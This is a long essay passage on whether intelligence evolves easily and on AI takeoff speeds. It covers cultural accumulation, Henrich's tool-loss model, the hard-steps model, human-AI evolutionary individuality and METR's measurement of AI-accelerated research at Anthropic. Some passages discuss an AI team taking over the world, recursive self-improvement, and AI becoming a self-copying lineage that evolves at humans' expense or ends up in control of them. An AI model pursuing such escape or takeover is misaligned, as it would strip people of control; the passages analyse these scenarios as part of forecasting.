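Ancient DNA lets researchers follow a variant's frequency over time. In 2015 Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared the DNA of 230 ancient people from western Eurasia with that of modern Europeans and found strong signs of selection in 12 places in the genome. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues, in work first released in 2024, analysed DNA from 8,433 ancient people from the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people, and identified 347 such places. One variant, now the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, rose from almost nothing to about 20 per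 cent of the population's gene copies in 4,000 years.

Akbari and colleagues also reported, in a more contested result, that combinations of variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common. But these associations come from modern industrial societies. Nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, so selection may have favoured some other effect of the same variants, and the researchers say it is unclear which traits were useful at the time.

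Genetic scores can also pick up differences in ancestry and upbringing. In 2019 two research groups showed that hidden differences in ancestry had produced much of the earlier evidence for selection on height in Europe. Even if the new result is correct, it describes change over time in one region and gives no basis for comparing living populations.

If the result holds, selection was still favoring variants that improved some mental ability, as Yudkowsky would expect. But selection can reverse. Augustine Kong and colleagues studied Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, and reported in 2017 that genetic scores for education had fallen by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. People with higher scores had fewer children. Evolution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to improve a mind, because it preserves only the improvements that increase reproduction. No one has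 found genetic change fast enough to explain how humans went from the first farms to spaceflight in about ten thousand years.

### Culture as the source of human power

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Robin Hanson argues that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Language made knowledge more precise and easier to pass on, and people with free hands and wide ranges had more use for it. Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits below a certain threshold. Chimpanzees remained below it and could not copy human methods, so they gained nothing from human progress. On this account, a modest difference between brains could produce an enormous difference in power.

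*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses a calculation to show how such a threshold could arise. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 per cent it survives about twenty, and by the same formula it would survive a hundred at 99 per cent. A small improvement in memory or attention could greatly increase how much a group retains.

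In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something, children and chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials and orangutans in 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution and following someone's gaze, the children succeeded in about 74 per cent of trials and the apes in only 33 to 36 per cent. If the children's advantage came from greater general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

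Children outperform apes on more kinds of tasks as they grow. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages. At two, the children led only on social tasks. By four, they also led on physical tasks, while the apes still performed as they had at two. The children may have gained the additional skills through social learning, but a general ability that develops later in humans would produce the same pattern.

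Equal scores on the physical tasks are also weaker evidence than they appear. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If a chimpanzee scores about the same as a bird with a brain smaller than a walnut, such tests could easily fail to detect a difference between a chimpanzee and a child.

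The social tasks gave the children one advantage, which the primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Humans tested both groups, so the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. Michael Tomasello, who worked on both comparisons of children and apes, had earlier concluded that children imitate a demonstrator's actions, whereas chimpanzees only try to reproduce the result. Tomasello (2018) acknowledges that he had to soften this conclusion because of later experiments.

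Culture and individual intelligence may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared how zoo-housed orangutans of two species solved problems. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, did better than the more solitary Bornean ones. Forss and colleagues suggest that opportunities to learn from others strengthen selection for intelligence in general. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) raises the difficulty that an animal able to copy others has less need to work things out for itself.

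### Tools that small populations lost

Intelligent people can be helpless without the right culture. In 1854 the American naval officer Isaac Strain led an expedition into the jungle of Darien, in what is now Panama. His men could not make fish-hooks or canoes, or find enough edible fruits and seeds, and several starved. The Cuna people had prospered in the same forest for centuries.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a society can lose its skills if it becomes too small. His main example was Tasmania, which rising seas had long isolated from mainland Australia. Its people stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than people on the mainland.

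In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount that depends on α, the difficulty of the skill, but results vary by β, and a large group is more likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher. If N people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where a higher α/β means a harder skill. A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, and one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,600. A population that fell from 10,000 to 2,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, although nobody had become less intelligent.

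The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost their technology much faster. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows and arrows, and the survivors had to live without them. Inuit from the Baffin Island area reintroduced them about forty years later.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether tool variety is linked to population by counting types of fishing equipment in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The link is loose, since Yap, with about 4,800 people, had 43 types, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19.

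Critics think the environment explains differences in toolkits better than population size does. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits varied with the risk of food shortages but had little connection with population size. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited the way they lived. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues added that learners in real societies rarely get to copy the most skilled person in the population. Henrich and others replied that the relevant population size is the number of people who exchange knowledge, which a local headcount may not capture.

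Population size alone does not determine technology, and the Tasmanians may have abandoned some tools because they no longer needed them. That does not explain why the Polar Inuit lost kayaks, which they adopted again once someone could teach them. Their case is good evidence that a group can lose valuable technology without any change in its members' brains.

### Whether the human leap could happen again

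Hanson concludes that future superintelligences will get most of their ability from vast knowledge and computing power, and little from new ways of designing a mind. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks language and culture likewise came from several modest improvements to the brain. He therefore considers it very unlikely that one AI team could make a single discovery and take over the world within weeks.

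Paul Christiano accepts that humans leapt ahead of other apes, but denies that this shows much about AI. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. So a simple change might have made them far better at all three, even though selection had not favoured it earlier. Selection also acts on individuals, who benefit little from passing knowledge to the next generation. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements earlier and in smaller steps.

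*Arguments about fast takeoff* argues that before developers build a powerful AI, they can build a somewhat worse version that would have almost as large an effect. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double within four years before it first doubles within one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

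In the annotated discussion Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that evolution shows what is possible in the design of minds, regardless of what it was selecting for. Brains that evolved to make hand-axes and outwit other people could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that a few genetic changes must have brought ability in many fields at once. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but far less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world.

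Language models have so far fitted Christiano's account better, because they had many commercial uses long before they could do most human work. But Ngo doubts that developers will always notice simple improvements early. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early version of them.

Another possibility is that humans made a one-time gain by crossing two thresholds, when they began to accumulate knowledge and to think about abstract subjects such as algebra. Yudkowsky accepts that these thresholds exist but doubts that humans are far past them. People cannot transfer a complete skill to someone else or make a thousand copies of an expert, so he thinks humans may have realised only about 1 per cent of the benefits of sharing knowledge. Civilisation seems to have gained more from printing than from speech or writing, which he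 takes as evidence that more sharing can still bring large gains.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The human record cannot settle this, because only one surviving species has crossed the threshold. His reply about abstract thought is stronger. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so humans have not reached the limit of what a mind can grasp.

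### Machines that already copy what they learn

AI companies can already run thousands of copies of a model, each with everything the original learned in training. What one copy discovers while working still reaches the others only through written records or further training. If Yudkowsky is right, machines that can also redesign their own methods of thinking will improve much faster than humans did, because human culture never gave people better brains. One project could then pull far ahead of the others.

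Hanson's view implies that machines would gain power by accumulating and exchanging knowledge. Growth could be very fast, but many companies would contribute and benefit, so no single system would be likely to get far ahead of the others.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that we should not expect AI to repeat the sudden leap in human abilities. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, and human abilities rose rapidly once people began to preserve this knowledge. AI developers have always been able to save their data, programs and trained models, so they cannot gain as much from a similar change.

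Henrich's model suggests a limit to the value of copying. If machines copy perfectly, α is zero, so they never lose a skill and need no minimum population. But increasing the number of learners from a thousand to a million makes skill improve less than twice as fast, because the rate grows with the logarithm of that number. Identical copies may also vary little in what they try, which would make β small. The formula describes people imitating one another and leaves out planned research, where copies can divide up the work. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a million copies of one model would discover as much as a million different researchers.

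Developers could test Yudkowsky's view against Hanson's by changing a model's design while keeping its training data and computing power the same. A large improvement across many unrelated fields would support Yudkowsky. Hanson's explanation would look more plausible if design changes usually brought small gains while more data and computing power brought large ones.

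## Whether evolution tends towards intelligence, and whether technology is part of it

The hominin record covers one lineage over seven million years, but Kurzweil claims that evolution as a whole has moved towards greater intelligence since the first cells and now does so through machines. He is right only if evolution has a direction and technology evolves in the same sense as living things do.

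### Gould's random walk

In his 1996 book *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity can spread without anything pushing it upwards. He imagined a drunk man leaving a bar, with a wall on one side and the gutter on the other. The man staggers at random, as often towards one as the other, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter although nothing draws him there.

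Gould argued that life began next to such a wall, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. The earliest organisms had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. The most complex organism alive would therefore tend to get more complex over time, even if most lineages were as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. Typical organisms would stay near the wall, as they have. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites estimates of about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today, against 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans.

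Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall and each repeatedly moves one step up or down at random. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 steps from the wall and the farthest is about 34. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 80 and 340. The farthest lineage keeps advancing, but in a hundred times as many steps it gets only ten times as far. This simple version of the model therefore explains a rising maximum but not the acceleration that Kurzweil describes. The maximum could rise faster if lineages multiplied, or if each step changed complexity by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

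If evolution tends towards complexity, the trend should appear in lineages well above the minimum complexity, which can become either simpler or more complex. The biologist Daniel McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general bias towards complexity. His comparison did not cover brains, which grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. That growth is consistent with Gould's argument, since selection can favour larger brains in one group for a while without favouring them everywhere.

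### Convergence and the major transitions

Convergence is better evidence of a direction. It occurs when lineages independently evolve similar traits, such as eyes, which have evolved perhaps 40 times. Shulman and Bostrom look for convergence in intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

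These cases make it unlikely that complex learning and tool use needed extraordinary luck once animals had nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could not extend much further, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a general reasoner. The lineages may also have inherited the same lucky trait. Eyes in very different animals all use one family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had, and an equally obscure trait of that ancestor may have made later brains possible. Octopuses and crows also have not built up technology over generations.

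The major evolutionary transitions also appear to give evolution a direction. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed these transitions in 1995, beginning with the first self-copying molecules and ending with human language. They defined a transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information, which is close to how Kurzweil defines his epochs.

Biologists have since narrowed the definition of a major transition to cases where separate units become parts of a new unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole, as when single cells formed the first animals. Language does not meet this definition, because people who speak to one another still reproduce separately. Some major transitions have nothing to do with human origins, such as the one that produced the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of specialised animals. Mills, Macalady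 and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, therefore call it a category error to treat the transitions as a list of steps towards intelligence.

### What observers can infer from their own existence

Chalmers and Moravec both argued that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not by itself show that intelligence evolves easily. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every species that asks how likely it was will find that its own ancestors became intelligent. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

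Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1 per cent would be after tails, so you should be about 99 per cent sure of heads.
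- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for a larger population. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you learn your room number, and afterwards the two considerations cancel, leaving even odds.

The second approach strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers if it did, and this holds however strong the biological evidence against that view is. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who reasons this way should still bet heavily on easy evolution even with odds of a trillion trillion to one against it. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the approach.

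Under the first approach, human existence is almost no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, but other facts can still be evidence. Humans would exist whether or not crows could make hooks, so the abilities of crows are fair evidence. The dates of past events are evidence too.

### Hard steps or a late start

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that humans exist because Earth was lucky. He reasoned that biology has little to do with the physics of stars, so a close match between the two times would be a coincidence. If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a planet stays habitable, humans should have appeared when Earth was young. They appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion.

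In his model, the luck lies in completing a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, but those who succeed spend about the same time on each of the three hardest locks, because only unusually quick attempts fit into the hour. Hard steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history, even if some are much harder than others.

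The model also limits how many hard steps there are likely to have been, because successful planets tend to finish later when there are more steps. The chance of completing n steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable life, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early is 0.8^n.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
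|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Evolution could therefore have depended on a few extraordinary accidents, but not on hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that another fell within that period is about 1 in 200. So most of the growth of hominin brains probably did not need extraordinary luck, which fits both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's accounts of it.

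Mills and colleagues question the model because Carter treated the environment as if it had always been suitable for humans. Earth's atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for about the first two billion years, and conditions may have remained unsuitable for large animals after that. If each stage of evolution followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it, humans arrived late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them.

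This alternative requires an explanation for why events such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that some happened more than once, but that the other occurrences left no trace. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but the amoeba *Paulinella* did much the same around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know of them. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented a second from doing so. Humans may have done this to other hominins, which would make human-like intelligence look less likely to evolve than it is.

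*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defends a revised model that accepts part of this criticism. The origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have been a hard step, but the oxygen took about half a billion years to accumulate. More than a billion years also passed between the first complex cells and the rise of animals. Watson subtracts such delays and arrives at two or three hard steps. The effect of subtracting them can be calculated roughly. In the model, the last of n steps comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. If the delays are ignored, humans took 4.5 of the 5.5 billion years available, which suggests four or five steps. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from both figures leaves 3 out of 4, which suggests three.

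Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model. Earth's history alone can't decide between the two accounts, but telescope observations of other planets might. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an atmosphere rich in oxygen from living things. Finding several planets with such oxygen-rich atmospheres would count heavily against his view.

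Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years and do not steadily shorten. Some supporters of the model prefer evenly spaced candidates, so this list, like Kurzweil's, is not neutral. But it again shows how much the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts depends on which events he counts.

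### Genes, culture and AI models

Technology could be part of evolution even if evolution does not tend towards intelligence. Technology would only have to change through variation, inheritance and selection.

| | Genes | Culture | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Copying errors, experiments and deliberate inventions | Random starting values, and engineers' choices of design and training data |
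| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | From anyone, including improvements made within a lifetime | Copied models, reused code and data, and training on another model's output |
| Selection | Survival and reproduction | What people imitate, buy or impose | Training, developers' tests and then demand from users |

All three columns fit a broad definition of evolution, and many biologists and anthropologists study culture this way. But mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas an engineer proposes changes that she expects to help. The usual method of training a neural network goes further by calculating which direction to change each adjustable number to reduce the error. Natural selection would also eliminate a design that works worse than the existing one, but an engineer can keep funding it for years if she expects it to eventually work better.

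Shulman and Bostrom's estimates suggest how much computation this foresight saves. They calculated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They thought shortcuts might reduce this by many orders of magnitude, but could not say how many. AI developers instead trained their systems on human writing, which already contained much of what evolved brains and thousands of years of culture had produced. Their success shows that machine intelligence is possible, but it is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily from nothing.

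Technology also differs from biology in how traits are inherited. Animal lineages hardly ever exchange genes once they have separated, so a bat cannot acquire a bird's feathers. Engineers can take parts from any branch of technology, including parts that nobody has used for a century. Borrowing also occurs in biology, since bacteria swap genes and complex cells began with a merger of simpler cells, but it is far more common in technology.

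Technological change can still be called evolution despite these differences. But the differences undermine any forecast that extends a biological rate to machines, because foresight and borrowing remove limits that set the pace of biological evolution. Success also means something different, since genes spread by causing more copies of themselves, while products spread because people choose them.

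### Whether humans and AI could become one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence could lead humans and AI to undergo a major evolutionary transition together, so that selection acted on the two as a unit. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, in which one microbe came to live inside another. They see early signs of such a transition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). AI systems already influence whom people marry and hire, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In time, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

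Dependence alone would not be enough. People depend on wheat without forming one organism with it. Evolutionary theory sets three conditions:

- human-AI pairs must differ in ways that affect how well they do;
- the pairs must give rise to new pairs;
- the new pairs must resemble the ones they came from.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) had already described a simple way to meet these conditions. Each child would receive a device carrying algorithms copied from its parents' devices. The AI would not need to enter human DNA, as long as society enforced this rule.

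*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes today's language models as lasting infrastructure that companies keep updating. These models can change which humans do well, but the human-AI pair does not reproduce. AI also develops so fast that a family could go through dozens of models in one human generation. Selection could hardly act on differences between families unless something personal, such as an assistant's stored memories, survived every replacement.

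Businesses may be better candidates. Rainey points out that firms vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were encoded in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into new firms within months, and the new firms would resemble the first. Competition would then favour firms that copied themselves reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who fitted the AI's routines.

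AI could also become a separate lineage that copies itself and evolves. Rainey's precedent is cancers that spread from one animal to another, including one that causes facial tumours in Tasmanian devils. Each began as cells of a single animal and now evolves on its own, at its hosts' expense. Humans and AI could also form a partnership, but it might be unequal. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the older or biological partner ends up in control.

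A true evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats whether it has one as a separate question. Humans may already belong to something like a larger organism. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes Andersson and Czárán's proposal that a closed group of people and its culture together became a new kind of proto-organism more than 500,000 years ago.

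### Erden's attempt to ground the singularity in biology

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that the singularity would continue the accelerating rise in complexity that began with life. He defines the singularity as a period when major breakthroughs come so quickly that they transform the human condition within a lifetime.

His argument relies on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how genes guide an embryo's growth. On this account, much of evolution consists of changes in when and where existing genes are active. When researchers switched on a gene called *Eyeless* in the wing of a fruit fly, an eye-like structure with light-sensing cells grew there. It could not see because it was not properly connected to the brain, but one small change had activated a whole set of instructions in a new place. Limbs also adapt as they develop. If a mutation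 lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so they do not each need a separate mutation.

Erden thinks that evolution accelerates because it can reuse such parts, and that technology accelerates because inventors recombine existing inventions. This mechanism is more specific than the one Kurzweil gave for his claim, and the biology behind it is sound. But reuse does not determine the rate of change. Erden's landmarks run from the first cells, up to 4 billion years ago, to the genus *Homo*, about 3 million years ago. He concedes that the intervals between them are roughly comparable, and infers acceleration from the growing size of each advance. He has no unit for measuring that size, and says he uses "exponential" only conceptually.

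He also argued that AI in its current form could not drive a singularity. Training a neural network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned before, unless developers include the old data in the new training. The networks are too tangled for people to understand or modify part by part. He thought they could not plan well towards goals, and that they would have serious difficulty expanding knowledge because they lack data on what nobody yet knows. He saw no path from such systems to recursive self-improvement, and proposed building AI from reusable modules that grow as they learn.

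Some of this still holds at the end of 2026. Researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside a large network, and in August Bostrom still listed continual learning as a missing ability. But Erden's main inference has failed. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge found one in November 2026 with Claude, a neural network. Training on problems with checkable answers also gives developers data that no human wrote.

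Forgetting turned out to matter less than Erden expected, because a company can train the next model on both the old material and the new. Knowledge then accumulates from one model to the next even if no single model learns continually. Natural selection similarly improved animals over generations, though no animal could rewrite its own genes. Erden's comparison with evolution is therefore evidence against the limit he inferred from it.

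### In what senses technology continues evolution

Technology continues evolution in that evolved minds produced it and it builds on inherited designs. It also continues evolution in the broad sense of a process in which variants arise, people copy some of them, and later versions reuse what worked. Both claims hold whether or not a singularity occurs.

The claim that technology is part of evolution is false if it means that natural selection acts on technology as it does on living things. Engineers plan ahead and borrow ideas freely, and in most of technology people do the selecting. There is also no good evidence that evolution as a whole was heading towards intelligence. Most life has stayed microbial, and the steps that led to humans look like a path mainly because humans see them in hindsight.

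No one yet knows how likely a technological species was to evolve once Earth had animals with brains, and evidence from other planets may be the only way to find out. It is also unclear whether humans and AI will together form a new evolutionary individual, because that depends on arrangements people have not yet made. One sign of it would be firms or families that pass on their own AI systems and succeed or fail depending on the systems they inherited.

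## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI makes AI research faster, and on how that effect changes as AI improves. Three patterns are easy to confuse. In a one-time speed-up, the pace of progress rises once and then stays level. In steady acceleration, the pace keeps rising, but only while companies keep adding people and chips. In an explosion, better AI speeds up research enough to keep the pace rising even if companies add neither. A pace that doubles within a year fits all three. In the following years, it might stay at 2 times the original pace, climb to 3 and then 4 times, or jump to 5 and then 25 times.

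### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from the nonprofit were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they studied internal benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

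Anthropic invited METR to do the work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment, though the companies it works with give it free use of their models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose the removal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than it should.

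METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

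The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

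METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, the pace would have risen by only a fifth without AI. Software progress may have sped up more than overall progress. If half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power, and that half continued at its old pace, then software progress must have tripled for the total to double.

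METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that a computer can check and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

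### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI also describe how much of their own work AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. It completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

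Neither share measures speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, which the 26 per cent figure leaves out. AI that writes a large share of the code can also save little time if engineers have to review it all.

Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

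In one common economic formula, the gain from producing more code depends heavily on how important coding is to research. The formula multiplies the inputs to research together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding has a power of one-third, eight times as much code doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. With a power of one-sixth, the same increase in code multiplies output by only 1.4.

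People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. In an earlier METR experiment, whose summary is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about self-reported gains.

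OpenAI reports that its staff use AI in practically every part of the company, and that agents which run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. This shows how widely the staff use AI, but not how much time it saves them. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Models remain weaker at deciding what to do than at carrying it out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at running well-specified experiments but having large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Salvaggio makes the same distinction in his case against recursive self-improvement. The distinction also matters for METR's result, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and is less sure how far that progress extends to other tasks.

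### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, does not depend on any company's internal records. METR sets the lengths by timing skilled people on the same tasks, most of which involve software. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates up to February 2026.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
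|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling times seem to be shrinking steadily, but the last one is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few that it failed. That interval puts the last doubling time anywhere from about 1.3 to 8 months.

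METR had updated its estimates in January 2026 and added longer tasks. From that update, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used a different measure, found no slowdown there by October.

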